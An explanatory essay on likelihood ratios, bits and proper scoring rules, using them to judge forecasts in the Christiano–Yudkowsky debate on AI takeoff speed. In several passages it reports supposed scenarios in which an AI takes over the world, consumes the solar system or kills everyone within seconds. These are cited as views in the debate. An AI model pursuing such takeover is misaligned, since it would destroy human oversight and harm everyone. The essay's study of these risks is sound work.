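# Bayes points and likelihood ratios: judging which view of AI takeoff the evidence favours

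## Takeoff views and the meaning of "Bayes points"

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. No completed takeoff exists to study, so people argue about how one is likely to unfold using economic history, earlier inventions, human evolution and the performance of AI systems so far. If years of visible upheaval come first, governments can react, and researchers can experiment on weaker systems while mistakes are still survivable. But if the jump comes without warning, researchers will need to have safety methods ready before they can test them on systems that capable.

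When an AI milestone arrives, people debating takeoff often award "Bayes points" to whoever seems to have predicted it. The name comes from Bayes' rule, which determines how much evidence should change a probability. In its most useful sense, a Bayes point is informal credit for having given an observed event a higher probability than a rival did. Awarding one requires a probability from each side, but most people with a view about takeoff never gave probabilities for the events they later claimed credit for.

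### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the shape of takeoff

On the continuous view, AI's abilities and economic effects will grow along fairly smooth, predictable trends, even if they grow fast. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for it in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. On the discontinuous view, AI's abilities will probably jump suddenly, with little economic warning. Its most prominent defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued for it in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

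Many writers call a continuous takeoff "slow" or "soft" and a discontinuous one "fast", "hard" or "FOOM". These labels are confusing because a continuous takeoff can also be fast. LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, a wiki entry on the forum that hosted much of this argument, defines a soft takeoff as one in which an AI improves itself over years or decades. But Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten describes Tom Davidson's model of a continuous takeoff, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year.

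Christiano made a testable prediction that world output will complete a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise the prediction could not fail, because any four years that end with a one-year doubling also contain a doubling. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World GDP currently doubles about every 25 years, or grows a little under 3% a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary of the dispute. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. Christiano therefore expects several years of growth at an unheard-of rate before the world economy starts to double in a single year.

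He starts from the observation that a worse version of a thing is usually easier to build. Before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have a very powerful one, which would already be worth enormous sums and change the economy. He thinks the history of technology mostly fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He isn't highly confident in this view, and Alexander reports that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

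When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay on a chat server in September 2021, Yudkowsky objected to its description of his side. Christiano had written of growth jumping from 3% a year to 3,000%, but Yudkowsky did not expect a year like that. In his main scenario, the economy keeps growing by an ordinary 5% a year until everyone dies within a few seconds. He argued that world GDP tends to stay on trend, and will do so until an AI arrives that can break the trend permanently. Weaker systems may be impressive in the laboratory, but their effect on GDP is held back by bureaucracy, slow adoption and regulation, such as the permission a self-driving car needs to use the road.

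He also denied that a system with 95% of the ingredients must have close to 95% of the effect. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than a tenth of the human impact on the environment. In a nuclear pile, the chain reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 and grows at 1.001. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology or doing science, so a large improvement could remain unused. Companies, he argued, will select AI for usefulness and will pick up such improvements early. Astral Codex Ten sides with Christiano here only in giving the chimpanzee comparison little weight.

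The output test does separate the two men. Yudkowsky was happy to argue for the opposite result, as long as an AI consuming the solar system within a few days counts as a one-year doubling. But the result will come only after four years of unprecedented growth if Christiano is right, and nobody will be alive to record it if Yudkowsky is. Until then, both predict the near future largely by extending existing trends, and, as Alexander puts it, "these worlds look the same until you are dead". Anyone who wants to compare the views sooner has to find smaller events on which they differ.

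### What people have meant by the phrase

The search for such events continued in the comments after the discussion appeared online in late 2021. Each man thought that recent events supported his view, though neither could produce probabilities from before they happened. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, and to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as the sort of shock that believers in smooth progress fail to foresee. Christiano replied that AlphaGo had hardly surprised him, and that GPT-3 was much closer to what he expected than to what Yudkowsky expected.

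Yudkowsky proposed that Christiano write up his view of the next five years. Ideally Yudkowsky would disagree with it, but if he didn't, Christiano would still get to be right and "collect Bayes points". Yudkowsky compared this with his own opinions on macroeconomics, where he could publish things that seemed obvious to him but contradicted the common takes on Twitter, and collect the points later even if nobody had argued with him. Points of this kind are earned relative to general opinion, so a forecast that Yudkowsky shared could earn Christiano credit relative to the common takes on Twitter but none relative to Yudkowsky. Christiano had already made the same point about Yudkowsky's claims, saying that if the two of them agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky couldn't later talk about how much the world had looked the way he said.

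Christiano wanted something narrower. Yudkowsky would put 20% on something crazy happening in some area, Christiano would put it at about 5%, and they would group five such cases together. Then, he wrote, "when none of them happen I get a bayes point". He saw little use in publishing his own forecasts alone. If he listed twenty events and two of them happened, that would not help anyone decide whose view deserved more attention without Yudkowsky's figures for the same twenty.

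Another commenter awarded Bayes points to OpenAI during a dispute over whether GPT-3 had broken with the trend in language models or continued it. The commenter thought GPT-3 had perhaps arrived two years early and was otherwise on trend, but still gave OpenAI the points for realising the importance of scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the amount of computing power, data and parameters behind it. The award implicitly compares OpenAI, which had staked money on scaling, with the researchers who doubted that scale alone would do much. It may well be fair, but nobody supplied a probability for either side, so its size can't be calculated.

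By 2022 the phrase's meaning had broadened further. Sempere (2022), in *Forecasting Newsletter*, listed a forecaster's post, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, among the highlights for May. The post criticised Yudkowsky and compared claims to a non-existent record to those of a pundit who always warns of a recession and takes credit at every selloff. By its standard, a forecaster deserves prestige only for forecasts that are registered in advance, stated with numbers, clear enough that people agree on whether the event happened, and numerous enough to rule out a fluke.

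A commenter answered that real outcomes show who was right without any such system, and that Yudkowsky deserved "a bajillion Bayes points" for founding the LessWrong community and being decades ahead on the dangers of AI. When pressed, the commenter explained that someone who keeps making good long-term decisions must be forecasting well, at least implicitly. This argument has some merit, but someone in the thread objected that Elon Musk's companies have succeeded spectacularly even though his predicted dates are famously bad. Success can also lead to more success, regardless of how good the forecasts behind it were.

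Other people use "Bayes points" to mean credit for honesty. In a separate discussion of the phrase, one participant gave the example of a researcher who invented a theory of AI alignment and then published a long account of its flaws. That is admirable, but it has no bearing on takeoff, because it involves no event to which two views gave different probabilities. Another participant took the phrase literally. On this reading, which is based on Bayes' theorem, hypothesis A scores one point if it gave the evidence twice the probability that hypothesis B did.

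### Bayes' rule in odds form

Take two views, A and B, and an event E. Bayes' rule for view A alone is

P(A given E) = P(A) × P(E given A) / P(E)

where P(A) is the probability of the view before the event and P(E given A) is the probability of the event if the view is true. Write the same line for B and divide one by the other. The term P(E) appears in both and cancels, which leaves

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

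The left-hand side is the posterior odds, the odds between the two views after taking the event into account. The first bracket is the prior odds, the odds before the event. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the event under one view divided by its probability under the other. Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. It is convenient that P(E) cancels, because calculating it would mean averaging over every view anyone might hold, and the comparison needs only two.

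Suppose a reader starts with even odds, 1 to 1, between views A and B. An event then happens that had a 60% probability under A and 20% under B. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of A. If A and B are the only views being considered, A now has a probability of 75%. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of a hundred possible worlds where A is true and a hundred where B is true, the event occurs in sixty of the A worlds and twenty of the B worlds, so A is true in sixty of the eighty worlds where the event occurs.

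The ratio doesn't depend on how large the two probabilities are. An event with a probability of 6% under A and 2% under B would also give a ratio of 3. A forecaster can think an event very unlikely and still earn credit when it happens, as long as the rival thought it even less likely.

If the event doesn't happen, B gets the credit. Its absence had a probability of 40% under A and 80% under B, so the ratio is one half, and a reader who began at even odds ends at 1 to 2. People who would have given A credit for the event must therefore give B credit for its absence, though a smaller amount.

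The likelihood ratio is the same for everybody who accepts the two probabilities. Where it leaves them depends on where they began:

| Probability of A before | Prior odds | Odds after a ratio of 3 | Probability of A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 33% | 1 to 2 | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 96% |

Someone who starts where Christiano did, with a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, would think the discontinuous view more likely than not after one such event in its favour. Someone who starts at 10% would still think that view probably wrong. These two people can agree completely about the evidence and do the arithmetic correctly, yet still disagree about takeoff.

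### Bits

Multiplying several likelihood ratios is awkward, so it is easier to add their logarithms. The base-2 logarithm of a likelihood ratio gives its size in bits. One bit doubles the odds, two bits quadruple them, and a ratio of 1 is zero bits. The ratio of 3 in the example is about 1.6 bits. On the literal reading of the phrase, one Bayes point is one bit.

Christiano's proposed batch fits that reading surprisingly well. He gave each of the crazy things a 95% chance of not happening and Yudkowsky gave it 80%, so each miss favours Christiano by a ratio of about 1.19, or a quarter of a bit. If the events are independent, five misses multiply to about 2.4, or 1.2 bits, which would have earned him slightly more than his one point. If exactly one of the five had happened, that hit would have favoured Yudkowsky by a factor of 4 and the four misses would have favoured Christiano by a factor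 of about 2, so the point would have gone to Yudkowsky. With the same probabilities, two hits out of twenty, the outcome Christiano thought so uninformative, would have favoured him by about 1.4 to 1, which is close to a draw.

The logarithmic measure is much older than the term "Bayes points". Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a version of it at Bletchley Park in 1940 to add up the evidence about each day's setting of the German naval Enigma machine. Their unit, the ban, multiplies the odds by ten. They named it after Banbury, the town where printers made the large sheets of card used in the method. Good called the quantity "weight of evidence". They also used the deciban, a tenth of a ban or about a third of a bit, which moves even odds to roughly 5 to 4. Good thought this was about the smallest change in belief that a person can notice. One miss in Christiano's batch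 falls below that threshold, which is a decent reason for batching. The statistician Harold Jeffreys, who drew up a verbal scale for likelihood ratios, classed anything under about 3.2 as barely worth mentioning. That class includes both a single Bayes point and the 3 to 1 ratio in the example.

Yudkowsky introduced the measure to the audience that later coined the slang in a 2005 essay called "A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation". In it, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, and the difference between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. Probabilities for rival outcomes must sum to one, so a forecaster can score well on one outcome only by risking a bad score on the others. The essay's cautionary example is a teacher who shows physics students a metal plate beside a hot radiator. The side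 near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. The students suggest convection or some oddity of the metal, but the teacher had turned the plate around before they came in. Their explanations would have fit a plate that was warm on the near side equally well, and such explanations score zero bits whichever side is warm.

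## What to write down before awarding a point

The physics students would have found the metal plate harder to explain away if their teacher had asked them, before they touched it, how likely the far side was to be the warmer one. Anyone who wants to award a Bayes point later needs the same sort of commitment on paper. The minimum record has five entries:

1. An event, with resolution criteria (the written rules that decide whether it happened).
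2. The two views under comparison, with the name of the person who speaks for each.
3. A probability from each of them, with its date.
4. The likelihood ratio if the event happens.
5. The likelihood ratio if it doesn't, which is what the loser would have gained.

A bet from 2008 shows why the first entry matters. In the comments under *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, an essay Yudkowsky wrote during his debate with Hanson, he accepted $10 from a commenter who signed as Unknown. In return he promised to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody built a superintelligent AI without paying attention to "Friendliness", his word for making an AI's goals safe for humanity, and the world didn't end. Ignoring interest, the bet suits Yudkowsky only if he thinks that outcome is less than about 1% likely, and it suits Unknown only if Unknown thinks it is more likely than that. But other commenters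 asked what would count as an AI, how long the world had to last afterwards, and how Unknown would prove that the designers had ignored Friendliness. Unknown proposed an AI "clearly more intelligent than any human being" and a wait of one week. The question about Friendliness is the hardest to settle, because almost any developer can point to some work on safety, so the two sides could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about who won.

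If the record doesn't name the rival, the winner can pick one afterwards. A forecast of 30% for an event that then happened looks good beside a sceptic's 2% and poor beside a colleague's 60%. Naming only a school of thought isn't quite enough, because its members will differ. If half the supporters of the continuous view put an event at 2% and the other half at 10%, the view as a whole gave it about 6%. Statisticians who compare models similarly average each model's predictions over all its versions, weighted by how plausible each version seemed beforehand. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) points out that the final ratio depends on those weights.

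Forecasts also change, so an undated one is easy to misuse. In the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, one forecaster described how he answered a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when a single AI system would manage both language tasks and games. He predicted 2034, and the community predicted 2042, until DeepMind released Gato, one network that did both, in May 2022. He then changed his forecast to 2026. Scoring him on the 2026 forecast would give him credit for foreseeing the news that changed his mind.

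Without probabilities, people can agree on which view the evidence favours but not on how much. In the same comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected teams of about ten people to keep advancing the frontier of AI, while Christiano thought this was getting less plausible. Ten months later, another commenter counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka agreed that this was counterevidence, but said he had also expected huge teams to keep contributing. If Christiano would have put 95% on a huge team building the next leading model, he earned a quarter of a bit if Habryka would have said 80%, and five times as much if Habryka would have said 40%.

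The record should include the size of the ratio, because counting only wins rewards dishonesty. Suppose a rival gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster believes the chance is 20%. The point goes to whoever gave the higher number if the event happens, and to whoever gave the lower number if it doesn't. By the forecaster's own estimate, announcing 4% wins the point 80% of the time, while honestly announcing 20% wins it only 20% of the time.

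The fifth entry stops people from counting opposite outcomes as evidence for the same view. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives an old example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and attacked the trials in a book of 1631. He complained that the trials treated a woman's fear as proof of guilt, and her calm as proof too, since witches were said to put on a bold front. Spee noticed because he saw many cases, whereas someone who followed a single trial would have heard only half of the argument. Probability theory rules out this reasoning, because the average of the possible posterior probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, has to equal the prior. So if a startling AI result would count in favour of the discontinuous view, a year without one must count against it, at least slightly. Quiet years and startling ones can't both raise the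 view's probability, even if, as a supporter may argue, it also predicts quiet years until takeoff.

### Christiano's batches of bets

Christiano proposed a batch of five predictions, with Yudkowsky at 20% on each and himself at 5%, but did not name the events. If none of the five had happened, the likelihood ratio would have favoured Christiano by a factor of 2.4. That outcome had a 77% chance on Christiano's figures and a 33% chance on Yudkowsky's, so Yudkowsky would have lost the point about one time in three even if his numbers had been exactly right.

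Later in the discussion Christiano offered a version with eight events, at 12% from Yudkowsky and 4% from himself. He wrote that he would get a factor of 2 if they all came out his way, and that Yudkowsky would get about 1.5 if one of them didn't. The first figure is (0.96/0.88)^8, or 2.0. The second is a factor of 3 for the hit, divided by (0.96/0.88)^7 for the seven misses, which comes to 1.6. He left out the outcomes that would have hurt him most:

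| Events that happen, out of eight | Chance on Christiano's figures | Chance on Yudkowsky's figures | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 36% | 2.0 for Christiano |
| One | 24% | 39% | 1.6 for Yudkowsky |
| Two or more | 4% | 25% | 6.5 for Yudkowsky |

A reader who gives the two men even odds has a 54% chance of ending up at 67% for Christiano, a 32% chance of ending up at 38%, and a 14% chance of ending up at 13%. These average to 50%, as they must. Christiano will usually win a little and occasionally lose a lot, which is normal for anyone who bets against rare events, even when they are right to. These figures assume that the events are independent, but a single breakthrough could easily set off several of them.

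The arithmetic also bears out his doubts about a list of twenty forecasts with two hits. If he had given each of the twenty a 5% chance, the result would depend entirely on what somebody else had said:

| Rival's probability for each event | Likelihood ratio after two hits in twenty |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12 for Christiano |
| 5% | 1, so no credit either way |
| 10% | 1.5 for the rival |
| 20% | 1.4 for Christiano |

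The list alone gives some evidence about Christiano's calibration, meaning whether things he calls 5% likely happen about 5% of the time. Two in twenty is a little high but could easily be luck. The same list could still count as a clear win, a draw or a narrow loss.

### "I would not be surprised"

Much of the 2021 discussion didn't include numbers. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't be especially surprised to see machine translation jump into new domains. Christiano, who guessed that the business would grow more like twofold a year than tenfold, replied that he wasn't sure what that meant and needed much more resolution. An event can be unlikely without being surprising, such as a die landing on six. Yudkowsky also wrote that he "would not be surprised at all" if AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. When a commenter suggested a bet, he put the chance by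 the end of 2025 at 16% or more, and 16% is about the chance of rolling a six. The phrase also doesn't count against the speaker if the event fails to happen, because that wouldn't have surprised the speaker either.

Yudkowsky defends such statements by saying that he uses them to contradict other people. If somebody says the final slide into catastrophe definitely couldn't start in 2022, he answers that 2022 wouldn't surprise him. He says this may sound bold, but he is only expressing his ignorance. He had called this an "antiprediction" in the 2008 essay, using the example of a man who told a reporter that his odds in a new lottery were fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. To that man, "you won't win" sounds like a confident claim that needs evidence, but making it takes no special knowledge.

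Yudkowsky complained that people who deny that a breakthrough is coming soon are right in most years because it arrives in only one of them. Suppose a sceptic gives the breakthrough a 1% chance every year, Yudkowsky gives it 10%, and it arrives in the tenth year. The sceptic gains a factor of 1.1 in each of the nine quiet years, or about 2.4 in total, and then loses a factor of 10 in the tenth. Yudkowsky finishes ahead by about 4 to 1, even though the sceptic was right in nine of the ten years.

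But he gets that credit only because the sceptic said 1%. Against a rival who also said 10%, he would earn nothing when the breakthrough arrived, and against one who said 30% he would lose by a factor of 3. The quiet years should also count against him, since his own example was a slide that starts in 2022 and is over by 2024, and it didn't happen. If "would not surprise me" meant 5% and "definitely couldn't" meant 0.1%, the sceptic gained a factor of 1.05. That is tiny, but twenty independent statements like this, about events that never happened, would favour the sceptic by a factor of 2.7. Nobody can be awarded these points unless both sides' probabilities are stated as numbers.

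In 2008 Yudkowsky applied the idea to takeoff itself. He argued that an AI that improves itself explosively will probably do so in less than a week or more than a century, because the range in between covers little of a scale running from the shortest physical time to the age of the universe. He called this a pretty naive version of the argument, and it depends heavily on the scale. "Less than a week" covers much of the scale if you count in factors of ten but almost none if you count in years, so choosing a scale already makes a substantive claim about takeoff. One commenter objected that he kept arguing that such a jump was possible and implying that this made it inevitable. Another commenter, apparently Hanson, put the chance of a single AI suddenly taking over the world and killing or enslaving everyone at under 1%. Yudkowsky could earn credit against that figure by naming a higher one,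 but he couldn't earn any against the first commenter, who had said only that other outcomes were possible too.

### Scoring with logarithms

Christiano's first batch shows how the logarithmic scores from Yudkowsky's 2005 essay fit together with likelihood ratios. On the five misses, Christiano's score in bits is 5 × log₂ 0.95, or −0.37, and Yudkowsky's is 5 × log₂ 0.80, or −1.61. The difference is 1.24 bits, the logarithm of the same 2.4. This always works, because subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing the numbers:

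log₂ P(E given A) − log₂ P(E given B) = log₂ [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

Simpler scoring rules tend to go wrong. In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky imagines a light that flashes red 60% of the time, and blue and green 20% each. Players divide a dollar of play money among the colours and keep what they bet on the colour that flashes. A player who matches the true frequencies, betting 60, 20 and 20 cents, earns an average of 44 cents a round. Betting the whole dollar on red earns an average of 60 cents, so the rule rewards players for exaggerating their confidence.

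*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines a scoring rule as strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. Under it, a forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance expects to score −0.72 bits if she reports 20%, −0.92 if she reports 5%, and −1 if she reports 50%. Her report doesn't affect her rival's score, so reporting her true belief is still best when the prize is the difference between their scores. She therefore has no reason to undercut a rival's 5% with a 4% she doesn't believe.

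The logarithmic score has strictly proper alternatives, most commonly the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) reports that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses Brier scores and Metaculus uses logarithmic ones. Yudkowsky prefers the logarithm because it gives the same total whether a forecaster predicts two events together or one after the other. A forecaster who gives green 60% on the first flash and then blue 25% on the second has given the sequence 15%, and only a logarithm turns that multiplication into a sum. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that the logarithmic score is also essentially the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. Bayes' rule needs only that probability from each side.

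The choice between the logarithmic and Brier scores matters most for rare events, which are what people argue about in takeoff debates. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. The likelihood ratio is 50, or 5.6 bits, but the Brier penalties are 0.90 and 1.00, a gap of about 0.1. Forecasts of 50% and 41% would produce about the same Brier gap with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), which compares the two rules for events with very low probabilities, likewise finds that the logarithmic score penalises overconfidence heavily. A forecaster who says something definitely couldn't happen, and means a probability of zero, gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity if it does.

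### When a third view beats both

Suppose an event happens that had a probability of 1% under view A and 2% under view B. The likelihood ratio favours B by 2 to 1, which is a full Bayes point. But if the event had a probability of 50% under a third view, C, the ratio favours C over B by 25 to 1 and over A by 50 to 1. A reader who started with 45% on A, 45% on B and 10% on C would end with 7% on A, 14% on B and 79% on C. B's probability would fall by about two-thirds, even though B gained a point against A.

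The award to B is still correct. *The One-Sided P-Value Paradox* explains the statistician A. W. F. Edwards's law of likelihood, under which evidence can only support one hypothesis relative to another. A point for B over A therefore doesn't show that the evidence favours B over every other view. People may misread it that way, especially when two well-known figures have framed the debate and nobody has written down numbers for a third view.

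No one can list every possible third view, but a view's own probabilities can help show when one is needed. They imply an average score, and an actual score far below that is a warning. *Strictly confused*, an entry on Arbital, an explanatory website that Yudkowsky co-founded, calls a hypothesis in this position "strictly confused" by the data. The entry's example is the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 90% of the time. Over 100 flips, that hypothesis should lose about 47 bits on average. If half the flips land tails, it loses about 174, and something is clearly wrong with it even if nobody has yet thought of a fair coin.

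The same check works on Christiano's batch of eight. If six of the events had happened, Yudkowsky's 12% would have beaten Christiano's 4% by about 600 to 1. But Yudkowsky would have lost 18.7 bits, when his own forecasts implied an average loss of 4.2. Someone who had given every event 50% would have beaten him by about 1,700 to 1. The sensible conclusion would be that both men had badly misjudged this sort of event. A single event can rarely show this, because things with a 2% chance do happen one time in fifty.

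A commenter on the entry objected that the test goes outside Bayesian reasoning, since it uses the probabilities of results that didn't occur. That is true, and it's a good reason to let a bad score prompt a search for another hypothesis without changing the likelihood ratio. The test also can't detect some bad hypotheses. A fair-coin hypothesis loses exactly 100 bits on any 100 flips, so no sequence can leave it strictly confused. Even a hundred heads in a row count against it only in comparison with a rival such as a two-headed coin, which they favour by 2^100 to 1. The test likewise can't catch a forecaster who says 50% to everything.

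## Choosing an event on which the two views differ

If both views give an event the same probability, neither gains a point from the outcome, and if their probabilities are close, the gain is small. For example, if one view puts 90% on a trend continuing for another year and the other puts 85%, a continued trend favours the first view by a factor of 1.06, or less than a tenth of a bit. Christiano and Yudkowsky kept running into this problem in 2021. Yudkowsky said that since both of them had studied what good forecasters do, both would predict the near future "by extrapolating straight lines while those are available".

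Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the problem in another conversation that year. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, proposed betting on how many of a basket of performance measures would break above their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky liked the idea in principle but expected it to fail. He imagined pointing to a trend that AI systems were taking less and less time to go from matching humans at a task to far surpassing them. Christiano would call it a fine trend and bet on it too. Yudkowsky would protest that Christiano's view implied a constant interval, Christiano would answer that he was allowed to follow trends like anyone else, and they would have no disagreement to bet on.

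Yudkowsky thought that betting would be easier if neither of them could see the graphs and they knew only the values for two years, such as 2010 and 2011. This is a good suggestion, because someone who sees only two points has to rely on a general opinion about how often trends break, which is where the views are supposed to differ. Someone who sees the whole graph can mostly read off the answer. But the method would work only in fields that neither man knew much about, which excludes most of AI.

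Christiano had told Yudkowsky not to claim credit for years that went as both of them expected, and the same rule applies to Christiano. Five more years of steady progress on a benchmark don't favour his view if Yudkowsky would have predicted the same progress.

Christiano, however, suspected that they agreed less than Yudkowsky thought. He argued that if an AI can come out of nowhere and end the world, then products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes come out of nowhere too, and Yudkowsky should be a little surprised each time a new tool is only slightly better. They compared their expectations for Codex, OpenAI's new programming model. Christiano guessed that its value would climb quickly to less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two, and that he might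 bet on "literally anything else" but Christiano's path.

That is a real difference, because someone who thinks almost anything could happen can't put much probability on any one path. Christiano and Yudkowsky never fixed a range of revenues to bet on, but suppose Christiano had put 50% on some range and Yudkowsky, spreading his probability more widely, had put 20% on it. Revenue inside the range would have favoured Christiano's view by a factor of 2.5, and revenue outside it would have favoured Yudkowsky's by a factor of 1.6.

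### What quiet years can show

Suppose the discontinuous view gives a sudden jump in AI ability a 5% chance each year and the continuous view gives it 1%. These rates are only illustrative, since neither man stated one. Five years without a jump then give

(0.99 / 0.95)^5 ≈ 1.23

in favour of the continuous view, or 0.3 bits. A reader who began at even odds would now put that view at 55%. It would take about 17 quiet years to earn one full bit. A jump would favour the discontinuous view by a factor of 5, enough to cancel 39 quiet years.

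The answer depends heavily on the higher rate. If the rate under the discontinuous view were 20% a year, the same five years would count against it by a factor of 2.9, so a prediction that the jump is imminent loses noticeable support when the jump doesn't come. But if the rate were 1% for each of the first four years and 5% for the fifth, the factor would be only 1.04. Yudkowsky could reasonably hold a view like that, on the grounds that the danger rises as AI systems get stronger. He would then need to say in advance which years, or what level of ability, carry the higher rate. Otherwise he could postpone the dangerous period each time it passed without a jump.

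The same quiet year is also easy to count more than once. A year with no jump will usually have ordinary GDP growth, ordinary employment figures and no sudden fortunes. If both views expect all of these whenever there is no jump, listing them adds nothing to the 0.06 bits already counted for that year.

### Whether GPT-3 was a jump

People can also disagree about whether a year was quiet, as they did over GPT-3. The commenter who awarded OpenAI its Bayes points had used a graph of language models' prediction error on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, to judge that GPT-3 was at most about two years early. Prediction error measures how badly a model guesses the next piece of text.

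Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows the scaling of AI models, thought this was precise but answered the wrong question. You can't tell from the error alone that a model at 0.80 bits per character will be useful, while one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples, and Branwen challenged anyone to show him a 2018 forecast of the model size at which this would happen. He also wrote a mock interview in which a forecaster is asked at what error a model could hack computers, which ability would come next and how much money the next improvement would bring in, and can only offer to extend the trend line.

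Branwen also argued that a trend doesn't explain why it continues. He said progress consists of many stacked S-shaped curves and stops if nobody finds the next one. The search method behind the best Go programs had stalled before AlphaGo, and in 2021 programs that used only that method still couldn't approach the human champions. Yudkowsky largely agreed. He compared the gradualist argument to a shell game in which abilities jump around while somebody points to a smooth line underneath them and tells the audience to expect abilities to improve smoothly.

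Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to forecast the jobs AI would do, the money people would pay for it and its scores on any benchmark then in use. If those measures missed what mattered, Yudkowsky could propose others. Christiano also thought that people who work on such models usually extrapolate performance on tasks they care about, and that GPT-3 was news because trends had continued where pessimists expected them to break. Another commenter cited a Google paper on a chatbot, in which people's ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were rose almost linearly as prediction error fell.

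Early results from BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 varied text tasks, seemed to support the other view. The average score rose slowly with model size up to about ten billion parameters and then much faster, and on some tasks it jumped from near zero to almost human level. But a score that runs from 0 to 1 often follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle. Contributors may also have preferred tasks that small models failed and larger ones were starting to pass, as one commenter suggested, so some of the abruptness could come from the choice of tasks.

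Branwen was right that people could tell very little from a smooth error curve about what they would be able to do with GPT-3. But that doesn't earn Yudkowsky a Bayes point. He and Christiano would both have extended the line for prediction error, so the likelihood ratio there is close to 1. Nobody produced an earlier probability from either man for what users could do, so that ratio is unknown. Christiano would accept revenue as a measure, but Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to hold it back, so smooth revenue growth wouldn't count for much against him.

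When the question is asked matters as much as what it measures. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016 was a shock by the standards of 2014 but mildly expected by the week it happened. In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the recent progress of Go programs and guessed that they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Just before the match, Good Judgment Open put AlphaGo's chances at 65% and Metaculus put them at 64%, although Yudkowsky remembered a figure of 20% from expert forecasters.

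### Bets that pay out late or never

Yudkowsky named some events that he would concede to Christiano. He said that spending more than $50 billion on a single model would feel a little more like Christiano's world than his own, and that spending $10 trillion on one, or paying ordinary, fairly good programmers $20 million a year, would feel much more like it. He chose the $10 trillion figure because he thought spending on that scale was unlikely, so conceding it didn't feel like "giving away Bayes points inside my own mainline".

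But Christiano didn't expect these things either. He thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on a training run until humanity had faced the risk of misaligned AI, and he never expected many programmers to earn even $10 million. He therefore loses nothing if neither event happens. He would rather have bet on training runs costing $1 billion, which he assumed he considered much more likely than Yudkowsky did. Asking people what they expect before choosing an event is useful because they may think an event unlikely even if it sounds typical of their view.

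Rapid growth was more promising because Christiano did predict it, giving a probability of more than 25% that the world economy would grow by over 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Four years of 10% growth compound to 46%, well short of a doubling. To count, the growth would have to feel as if it came from automation, and both Christiano and Yudkowsky would have to find the accounting plausible. Yudkowsky had already raised the problem of recoveries, in which an economy grows by 10% on paper after a pandemic year with no growth.

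The difficulty was how Yudkowsky could win. In this table, the 25% is Christiano's and the other probabilities are invented:

| By 2045 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years of growth above 10% | 25% | 2% | 12.5 for Christiano |
| The world ends without them | 15% | 60% | 4 for Yudkowsky |
| Neither | 60% | 38% | 1.6 for Christiano |

On these numbers, Yudkowsky gains only if the world ends, and then nobody will be left to credit him. If everyone is alive in 2045 and there has been no boom, he was right about growth, but the evidence still favours Christiano because Yudkowsky expected the world to have ended. Christiano therefore suggested that Yudkowsky should win as soon as the end of the world looked too close to allow four more years of growth, for example if the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted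 that such conditions were rather arbitrary. Removing the 2045 deadline would have raised Christiano's probability, but it would have made winning even harder for Yudkowsky.

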